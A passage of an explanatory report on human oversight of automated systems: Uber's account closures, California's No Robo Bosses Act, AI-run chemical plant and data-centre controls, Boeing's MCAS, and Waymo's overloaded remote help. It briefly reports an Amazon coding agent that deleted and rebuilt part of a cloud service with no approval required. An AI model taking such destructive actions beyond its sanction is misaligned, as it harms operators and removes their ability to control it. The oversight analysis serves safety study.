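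When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer. The researchers suggest that these applicants saw it as fairer, more standardised or more convenient, according to Chicago Booth Review. But they also had lower average test scores than those who didn't pick it. Recruiters who learned this might hold the choice against applicants, including good ones who only wanted an evening interview. A company could hide the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision, although the interview recording might reveal it.

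### How Uber closed drivers' accounts

The recruiter in the PSG experiment had an interview and a test result to judge, but Uber's drivers in Europe lost their work after a review in which nobody spoke to them. A group of drivers, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, had asked Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, how their algorithms worked. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases against the two companies.

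One of the cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, which stopped them from earning money through the app. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber sent them a notice that they had broken its terms, but had no personal contact with them and gave them no hearing.

Uber said its staff had made the decisions. Its software looked for possible fraud, and a specialist team then investigated each signal using internal protocols and its own experience. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's explanation and found that the decisions weren't fully automated.

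The drivers had lost partly because they hadn't contested Uber's description of its review. In civil cases, Dutch courts treat an uncontested statement as proven, as EU Law Analysis (2021) explains. The drivers were poorly placed to contest the description, since the review team worked in Kraków and had never contacted them.

The appeal court overturned that finding, holding that Uber hadn't shown that the team's part was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court saw no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and only then decided whether to close the account. The staff may have read every file with care, but Uber had to provide evidence that their work could affect the outcome.

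The finding that the human review was symbolic mattered because the drivers were relying on the GDPR's rules for decisions based solely on automated processing, and under those rules Uber owed them an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on the three judgments, says that the companies had to disclose the factors in the decisions and roughly how much each one counted. The court rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything, though it refused one driver's request.

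The Ola case covered other automated judgments, including the company's estimates of how likely drivers were to be committing fraud, its profiles of their earnings and its allocation of rides. A driver can lose income through any of these without being formally dismissed.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber hadn't complied with the ruling in the drivers' favour and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). That dispute concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK.

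The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber over automated account suspensions and closures between 2018 and 2022. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber* reports the regulator's claim that a computer sometimes permanently closed the accounts of drivers with low ratings. Uber denies this and says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Even a brief suspension costs a driver some income before anyone has checked the evidence.

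### Four things a reviewer needs

Under European data protection guidelines, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam judgment is a reason to require that the reviewer also have the relevant information. The fourth condition, time, comes from neither source, but the other three are of little use without it. Together, the four conditions are a practical test of whether a review could have changed the decision.

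- **Information.** Suppose software flags a driver because he takes the same passenger on the same short trip three times a week, a pattern that might mean fake rides. In fact she is going to dialysis. The trip records look the same either way, so a reviewer who reads only those records can't clear him. A phone call could.
- **Competence.** The reviewer needs to know what the software treats as suspicious and how often honest drivers do the same thing. Otherwise the dialysis trips look like confirmation.
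- **Time.** A reviewer who has a minute for each case can't wait for the driver to find the passenger's appointment letter.
- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to keep the account open, and do so without being punished for it later.

Uber's rule that two employees must agree to deactivate a driver's account formally allowed either one to block the decision. How much this helped depends on whether they judged independently. If the second employee copied the first, or both relied on the same misleading trip log, they would mostly make the same mistakes, and the second review would give drivers almost no extra protection.

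Records of reversals are good evidence that the review works. Suppose the software is wrong about 2% of the drivers it flags and reviewers catch half of its mistakes. In 1,000 cases they should reverse about ten decisions, and the chance that they reverse none is about one in 23,000. A company with no reversals in 1,000 cases therefore has either extremely accurate software or reviewers who aren't finding its mistakes. A few reversals don't prove that the review is good, but a company with none has to show in some other way that its staff could have changed the result.

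Metikoš criticizes the Amsterdam court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A worker needs an explanation just as much when a person makes the final decision but relies mostly on an algorithm. Under this limit, a driver whose reviewer carefully reached the wrong conclusion could be entitled to less information about the algorithm than a driver whose reviewer barely looked at the case. A company could also improve its review just enough to avoid the duty to explain, though the better review would at least improve the driver's chance of keeping his account.

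### California's law on automated dismissal

California's law avoids part of this problem by also covering decisions in which a person is involved. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first such law in the country.

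The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an automated decision system as a computational process that produces a score, classification, recommendation or other simplified output. The process must derive from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, assist or replace human judgement, and materially affect people. The definition covers an AI agent that recommends dismissing someone, and also much simpler software. It excludes spam filters, calculators and plain databases.

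An employer may not rely solely on an algorithmic system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work, or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

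This last rule gives the reviewer considerable authority. The law is less strict about what information the reviewer must use. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the reviewer must supply separate evidence, but the text of the law allows the reviewer to use the system's input data as corroboration.

Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded two idle hours a day. Her supervisor opens the scanner log, sees the idle hours and confirms the recommendation. If the scanner kept losing its connection, the log is wrong, but on a literal reading of the law the supervisor has still corroborated the decision. He would have found the mistake by counting the parcels she packed or by asking her. The law allows these checks but doesn't require them, set a minimum time for the review or specify what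 the reviewer must know.

When an employer has relied primarily on a system, it must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, state that a person corroborated the output, and explain that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a meaningful description of her data that the system used. For the packer, the description might show hours recorded as idle when she knows she was working.

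The law also bans employers from using these systems to infer characteristics such as an employee's race or disability, or to predict which employees will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. It doesn't apply to workers whose union contract explicitly waives it, if the contract gives them other protection from management by algorithm. A narrow exemption covers some aircraft and defence work.

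### What the legislature removed

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) sets out the main differences.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion | Discipline and dismissal |
| People covered | Employees, job applicants and independent contractors | Employees |
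| Notice | Before use in most cases, as well as afterwards | Afterwards, if the employer relied primarily on the system |

ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) quotes Newsom's earlier objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The narrower law addresses that objection, but it wouldn't help an applicant such as Mobley, who never became an employee. It also wouldn't help a driver who works as an independent contractor, even if the review before his account was closed was only symbolic.

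The legislature narrowed SB 947 further as it considered the bill. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions covered the deactivation of workers' accounts, let workers obtain a copy of 12 months of their data, and allowed them to sue for damages. The word "deactivation" remains in one clause of the final text, and lawyers may dispute its effect.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, called it a way to stop some of the worst abuses of AI at work. McNerney pointed to monitoring software that had led employers to dismiss people by mistake and argued that such systems are prone to errors and bias.

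Employer groups opposed the legislation. California Farm Bureau's *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026) objected to new compliance duties and potential liability, and the state's hospital association joined a coalition against the bill. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) warns that the definition of an automated decision system could cover attendance trackers, productivity scores and customer ratings, and that the law leaves "primarily relies" undefined.

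The second complaint is stronger than the first. An employer can keep its attendance tracker without extra work as long as it bases dismissals mainly on other evidence. But it can't easily tell whether it meets that condition. If a manager reads a low productivity score, looks briefly at the employee's file and dismisses her, reasonable people could disagree about whether he relied primarily on the score.

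Cost is a weak objection to review when someone's job is at stake. Suppose a review costs $60 and a mistaken dismissal costs the employee $10,000 in lost wages. Under the escalation threshold rule, an employer that counted the employee's loss as its own could skip the review only if the software was right more than 99.4% of the time.

### Enforcing the California law

The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which is small for a large employer. If the state caught one in ten unreviewed dismissals, the penalty would average $50 per dismissal, less than the $60 cost of a review. The employer's financial risk is higher than that, because skipping both the review and the notice could count as two violations, and the state can also ask a court for punitive damages and legal fees. Whether employers comply will depend mostly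 on how many cases the commissioner and prosecutors have the staff to pursue.

California's rule on proof favours employees. Once the state shows that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it met its duties. The Uber drivers lost in 2021 because they hadn't challenged Uber's account of a review they had never seen. A Californian employer in the same position would have to produce its own evidence, so it has good reason to record what each reviewer read and why they agreed with the system.

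But an employee may not know that she has a case. Her employer has to send the notice only if it relied primarily on the system, and the employer is the first to judge whether it did. If it decides that it didn't, because the manager glanced at the packer's file, she may never learn that software recommended her dismissal and will have little reason to complain to the commissioner. A duty to disclose any use of such a system in a dismissal would close this gap without bringing back the general notices that Newsom rejected.

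Even an employee who receives the notice has no right under the law to appeal to her employer. The notice must name a person she can contact for more information, but the law doesn't require that person to have the power to give her the job back.

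## AI in control of industrial plant

In a chemical plant, a controller's mistake can start a fire within minutes, and nobody can reverse that, whereas a dismissed worker may get her job back if somebody finds the mistake a month later. A person who is supposed to override the controller therefore has to act in time, and the plant needs a defence that still works if they don't.

### Control loops and shutdown systems

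Most industrial equipment runs on control loops. In a tank, for example, a sensor measures the level of the liquid, a controller compares it with the setpoint (the level the operators want), and the controller adjusts a valve. Then the loop repeats. The standard method, PID control, works out the adjustment from the gap between the setpoint and the measurement:

adjustment = P × present gap + I × accumulated gap + D × rate of change of the gap.

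Engineers choose P, I and D to suit the equipment. P corrects a level that is wrong now, I corrects a level that has stayed slightly wrong for an hour, and D damps the correction as the level approaches the setpoint.

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, says that PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once or setpoints change often. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and updates the setpoints. Where neither method works, operators move the valves by hand.

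AI can advise an operator on setpoints for an industrial plant. It can also act on the plant itself, either by entering the setpoints and leaving an ordinary controller to move the valves, or by moving the valves directly.

A plant also needs protection from its own controller. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, it can prevent a pump from starting while its outlet valve is closed. A safety instrumented system shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Ideally it has its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the controller can't disable it. If the level sensor in a tank sticks at 50%, the controller may keep filling the tank, but a separate switch near the top can still close the inlet.

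A shutdown system protects only against dangers its designers foresaw. It also needs a safe state to move the equipment into, which a chemical plant usually has but an aircraft in flight lacks, because it can't stop in mid-air.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

In January 2022 an AI system began to run part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady, and using as much waste heat as possible saves steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance. Conventional controllers had failed to maintain it, so operators had adjusted two valves by hand.

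Yokogawa's AI controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it closer to a goal. The controller learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. The companies then checked its choices against operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. According to Yokogawa's undated account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators next typed its proposed valve settings into the control system themselves, which is a form of write staging.

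The AI moved the two valves itself only after these steps. It took readings from the plant's sensors and worked within 5% of the target level. The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could take over by stopping the AI and returning to the normal control system.

Yokogawa's AI ran a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant for 35 days with essentially no human intervention, and the column's product met the standard for sale. ENEOS Materials adopted the system after nearly a year of testing, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40% less steam under AI control than under manual control. That figure comes from the companies that sold and bought the system, and some of the saving could reflect differences in weather or output between the two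 periods.

The evidence that the AI can handle changes to the plant is less clear. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa highlighted that the same model could stay in use after maintenance work modified the plant. But the company later mentioned a new version, refined with data from the plant, that started up after that maintenance shutdown.

By the rule of three, a year without a serious failure is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of up to three serious failures a year. The case for the system's safety therefore depends more on the interlocks than on the AI's record.

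Stopping the AI also creates work, presumably for the operators, because conventional controllers had never managed these valves. Operators get less practice the longer the AI performs well. Masataka Masutani of ENEOS Materials named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's problems when he welcomed the system. Retirements would make the AI more useful but leave fewer people able to take over during a fault.

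During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They had the controls to stop it but were apparently unsure whether they had the authority, or whether the valve movements were a fault or a clever strategy. Plant staff say the operators are now comfortable with the AI, which may mean that they understand it better or that they have stopped questioning it.

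### Cooling Google's data centres

From 2016, an AI system that Google built with DeepMind, its AI laboratory, recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%. But staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, according to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). In the next version, the AI applied the settings itself.

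Every five minutes, Google's data-centre AI takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system picks the combination that uses the least energy within its safety limits. Software checks the choice against constraints that the operators wrote. The data centre's own control system then checks the choice against a second set of constraints before changing any settings. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, which reduced the savings.

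If the AI breaches a constraint, the equipment moves automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and conventional on-site rules then take over. Unlike at Yokkaichi, a Google operator who suspects a fault can therefore switch off the AI without having to do its job. A needless override also wastes only some electricity, so overriding early is much easier to justify.

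Unlike the agents in earlier sections, the system rejects any action in which it has low confidence and chooses another, whereas a lending agent would hand the case to a person. The system considers billions of possible actions every five minutes, so it could not ask a person about each doubtful one. The five-minute cycle also delays its response to faults. If a fan fails just after a reading, almost five minutes could pass before the AI takes the failure into account, so local controls have to handle anything that needs a faster response.

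Savings compared with past performance rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later. The advisory version's reported savings were 40%, but the two figures may not cover the same sites or use the same baseline, so they don't show that removing human approval made the cooling less efficient. Both figures are also old. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still calls Google's system the industry's most visible use of machine learning, but repeats the 40% figure.

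### What plants run now

Both controllers count as AI agents, although neither is built on a language model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives a rough picture of more recent practice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as dams, waterworks and factories.

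Plants typically use predictive machine-learning models close to the equipment. Some controllers run small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Other models detect early signs of a fault, predict when a machine will need maintenance, or recommend actions to operators. Suppliers of electricity grid devices are building in models that predict changes in grid frequency.

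According to CISA's list of AI uses, language models usually work in a company's business systems, sometimes on data exported from the plant. AI agents, including those built on language models, can help plan maintenance and organise work in those systems. In these uses, language models mostly advise people or handle office tasks and don't operate machinery. But the list mixes established uses with potential ones and isn't a survey, so some plants may have gone further. CISA also expects suppliers to sell devices whose AI can modify how equipment is controlled.

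An AI agent can affect safety without directly controlling equipment. For example, an agent that plans maintenance could postpone a pump inspection by six months, and nobody in the control room would see anything wrong until the pump failed. In CISA's fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, the stated risk is premature replacement of equipment, but a missed failure could do far more harm.

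### Why an operator may take over too late

The operators in Yokkaichi and at Google could take over whenever they chose, but that does not mean they would do it well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The operator may be left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including monitoring the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, with little support for doing them.

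According to Bainbridge, an operator who takes over from the automation needs manual skill to steady the process, and cognitive skill to find the fault and decide whether to shut down or recover. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. An out-of-practice doctor can often consult a colleague before acting, but a plant operator may not have time.

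Operators also tend to take over when the process is hardest to control, because an AI controller is most likely to fail in unusual conditions. In Yokkaichi, an operator might have to take over during a snowstorm, with the liquid already far from its target level.

One response is to give operators a fixed procedure. But *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variability is an indispensable asset, and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. When the procedure doesn't fit the fault, an operator who can depart from it is valuable. A designer can't count on every operator to do this, though, as the history of the Boeing 737 MAX shows.

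### Four seconds on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which did not use AI. If a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a wing-like surface on the tail, to push the nose down. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019. All 189 people on the first flight and all 157 on the second died.

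Pilots had two ways to override MCAS. Switches on the control wheel stopped or reversed the stabilizer, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. A pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's electric and automatic controls, after which the pilots had to adjust it by hand.

According to ThePrint's *Only 4 seconds to respond?*, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a failure of its automated MCAS system within one second and react within three more. Partly because it expected a timely response, Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as a "major" hazard, two levels below the most severe. With that rating, it did not have to do a more extensive analysis of how MCAS might fail. Boeing's confidence that pilots would override the system therefore lowered the standard the system had to meet.

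Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but under easier conditions. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, reports that Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that speed and altitude readings disagreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the Lion Air crew didn't know that MCAS existed, and Boeing had never simulated its repeated activation.

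A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before the crash. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, 55 times as long as Boeing had assumed. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how a third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain used the cutout switches to turn the system off. The problem returned when he turned it back on, so he switched it off again and flew to Jakarta with manual controls.

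But he didn't mention the stabilizer problem or the cutout switches in the maintenance log, so the engineers and the next crew missed the most useful thing he had learned. A plant or a bank can lose the benefit of an override in the same way if nobody records it.

The next day's crew used the switches on the control wheel to counter MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but never used the cutout switches. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer took about four minutes to find. After the crew reported a flight control problem without declaring an emergency, an air traffic controller gave them eight heading changes.

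MCAS first activated roughly eight minutes before the crash, so this crew had more than twice as long as the previous crew had needed. They spent much of that time holding the nose up and dealing with alerts and radio calls. The partial override kept them flying, but using it distracted them from finding the complete override.

Boeing's assumptions weren't the only cause. KNKT notes that the first officer had shown weaknesses with checklists and aircraft handling in training. But an override that works only for a strong crew isn't a sufficient safeguard. The NTSB says aircraft design should limit the consequences of human error, and stresses that its report didn't analyse the pilots' actions. If a designer allows four seconds for a response, a pilot who takes four minutes can look like the cause of the crash, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

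Stopping an automatic system doesn't undo what it has already done. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew more than the Lion Air crew, because after the Lion Air crash the US aviation regulator had ordered a flight manual change telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The flight data suggest that the crew did use them, but MCAS had already moved the stabilizer, and the pilots still had to pull hard to stay level. The data also suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS soon pushed the nose down again.

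### How much time the operator has

A plant can check whether its operators could take over in time by subtracting each stage of the response from the time available:

spare time = time until harm − detection − diagnosis − action.

Detection ends when a person notices the problem, and diagnosis ends when they know what to do. Action includes the time the equipment takes to respond.

Suppose a column like the one in Yokkaichi is damaged when its level reaches 15 percentage points above target. The AI wrongly opens a valve, and the level rises by one point a minute. An alarm sounds at five points above target, and the operator notices it a minute later, so detection takes six minutes. He needs five minutes to find the cause and one to stop the AI and close the valve. The level stops rising two minutes later. The table shows this case and four variations, with invented figures in minutes.

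| Case | Until harm | Detection | Diagnosis | Action | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 15 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Operator spends three minutes phoning for permission | 15 | 6 | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| AI can open the valve further, so the level rises twice as fast | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| Alarm sounds at two points above target | 15 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Operator stops the AI first and finds the cause later | 15 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

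Limiting how far the AI can move the valve gives the operator more time to respond, even if he gets no better at his job. So does giving him clear authority to stop the AI without asking permission. An earlier alarm also helps, but it will sound more often for harmless changes. ENEOS Materials hopes to hold its column within about 2% of the target level instead of 5%, which would let a plant set the alarm closer to the target with fewer extra false alarms.

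Stopping the AI before finding the cause of a problem works best when conventional automation can take over, as it can at Google. An operator who has to run the valves by hand may still need to know what went wrong before choosing the right setting.

Average diagnosis times can mislead. If most operators diagnose the fault in five minutes but one in ten takes 15, the slower operators will be far too late. An independent shutdown should therefore cover any case where the spare time is short or uncertain. If the shutdown closed the valve at ten points above target, it would act after five minutes even if the level was rising twice as fast. The level would stop rising after seven minutes, half a minute before the damage, without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

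### Who stays responsible

CISA and its partners say that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," meaning the protection of people and property from physical harm. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. They also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently.

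They advise plants to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. A safety threshold or a reading from a second sensor should bring a person in if an AI system changes the control logic. Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and the plant should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before that happens. Operators should keep up their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output with, for example, a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

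The Yokkaichi controller fits much of this advice, because it runs two valves behind existing interlocks and operators can stop it. Google's system fits less well in one respect, because its AI runs in the cloud, stays connected to the data centres and sends them instructions. The agencies prefer a plant to send data out without giving an AI system permanent access to its control network, because an attacker could use the same connection. Google controls both ends of its connection, which may reduce the risk but doesn't remove it.

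The guidance is voluntary, and each plant decides how far to "limit" AI control. Regulators may find it hard to be more precise for now. The agencies note that current international standards for AI mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

Saying that humans are responsible also doesn't specify which ones. In the Yokkaichi trial, JSR evaluated the system's safety, Yokogawa built and maintained the AI, and operators watched it run. If the AI had flooded the column, each could have blamed another. The agencies want plant owners to agree on these roles in advance with the AI's developer, the equipment supplier and anyone who connects the two, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an accident. Owners should also negotiate contracts that require disclosure of any AI in the equipment and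 let them switch it off. The AI should have its own identity in the plant's logs, so that an investigator can tell whether it or a person moved a valve.

A contract may name the shift operator as the person who must stop the AI. The plant could test whether the operator can do this by running unannounced drills on a simulator, with every alarm a real fault would set off.

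## Two failures of escalation: robotaxis in San Francisco and an Amazon cloud outage

Even when an AI agent escalates at the right time, a person must be available to respond. In December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco sent requests for help faster than the company's staff could answer them, and some cars stopped in the road while waiting. That same month, a coding agent at Amazon reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service, and no second person had to approve the change.

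### Dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's first public account, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from Waymo's remote staff before crossing, and waited at the junction for the answer.

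Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers. Signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

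Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in traffic as well as stops at dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

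The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

### What the remote staff can do

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer questions sent by the cars, and the car decides whether to use the answer. The staff don't drive the cars or watch over them. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry's remote staff, Waymo said the questions range from whether a passenger has left the car clean to how to get around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually settles the question itself before the answer arrives.

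The same letter describes one tool that comes closer to driving. Specially trained staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, they had used the tool only in training.

Here a person advised and the car decided, the reverse of the arrangement at the bank where software made recommendations to staff. A remote worker could tell a waiting car that it was safe to cross, or suggest a path out of an ambulance's way. If the car rejected the suggestion, someone had to go to the junction and move it. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and that firefighters or other first responders moved two.

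In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Not all of them could answer every question, because Waymo certifies staff separately for each type of request. The company treats its detailed staffing ratios as confidential, so the number of people free to answer questions about dark signals on 20 December isn't public.

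### How a queue grows

Suppose 70 people each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. If the cars send 300 a minute, the queue grows by 160 a minute, and after ten minutes 1,600 requests are waiting. A car that sends a request then will wait more than 11 minutes, even though the staff are working as fast as before. If demand then drops to 100 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear.

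With a fixed fleet, the queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. Suppose the 300 requests a minute come from 900 cars, each of which needs an answer after every three minutes of driving. The staff release 140 cars a minute, which is enough to keep 420 of them moving. The queue levels off at the other 480, more than half the fleet, which stand still for an average of 3.4 minutes at a time.

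Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard to do if each request goes to a different person as a separate question, because a remote worker could correctly tell a car to go while another Waymo was blocking it.

These figures are invented, and Waymo's real capacity for such requests was probably lower. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened within one hour and each had needed one confirmation, the cars would have sent about 117 requests a minute, which the staff in the example could have handled. So either answers took longer than 30 seconds, or fewer staff were available, or the cars also sent many repeat requests and questions about other problems.

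### When every car has the same doubt

Seventy people can seem like enough on an ordinary day. Suppose each of the 900 cars now asks for help once every nine minutes, which makes 100 requests a minute, and that the reasons are unrelated, such as a double-parked lorry or an unclear lane closure. Random variation would push demand above 140 requests for only about one minute every 11 days, and the staff would catch up almost at once.

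A power cut makes all the cars uncertain about the same thing at the same time. Each now sends a request every three minutes, and demand triples. Waymo would need 150 people to keep up, and more than half of them would have little to do on almost any other day. A six-hour surge of this size would add about 0.1% to the year's requests, so a manager who set staffing from the annual average would never notice it.

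The cars' caution was also partly unnecessary. Waymo wrote in its letter that a car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard. This causes little delay when an answer takes five seconds. But the escalation threshold reflects only the burden of the review itself, and in a queue every request also delays the ones behind it. A car that is 99% sure it can cross may therefore be wrong to ask when hundreds of others are waiting, even if asking would be right on a quiet afternoon.

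A bank's agent could overwhelm its loan officer in the same way. If a large employer changed the layout of its payslips and the agent could no longer read them, every application from that employer's staff would reach him at the same time. But those applications could wait a week without blocking anything, whereas a car waiting at a junction does harm immediately by blocking traffic.

An agent's behaviour while it waits therefore matters as much as the number of people available to answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car can likewise look for a place to pull over if it loses its connection. On 20 December the connection worked but the answers came late, so cars stayed where they were.

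Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. This limits the queue whatever causes the surge. Both companies were describing their own systems, and neither said how its system performed in a power cut of this size.

### An override on the same overloaded system

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's own timeline, that would have been up to 55 minutes earlier. The company already had some warning, because by 3 pm its facilities had lost power and it had begun to recall cars.

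An earlier suspension would have helped, but it wouldn't have emptied the streets, because a suspension only stops new trips. Cars already out still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot, and each crossing may produce another request. Waymo therefore told cars to park and brought them back in waves. Parking the 900 cars would have been much easier before 480 of them got stuck at junctions.

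The city couldn't stop the cars either. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

According to the Transportation Authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the emergency line. The cars' channel for requesting help and the city's channel for overriding them therefore failed at the same time. A deployer can avoid this by staffing the override line with people who don't answer routine requests.

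Waymo is fairly clearly responsible for the stoppage, because it built the cars, ran the service and decided how many remote staff to have on duty. Nobody blamed a remote worker, so no moral crumple zone formed. According to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, Waymo manager Sam Cooper told the hearing that the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". That covers the unanswered calls but doesn't clearly cover the blocked streets. Waymo's representatives also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity, so the city couldn't judge whether the next power cut would go better.

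### Fewer questions from the cars

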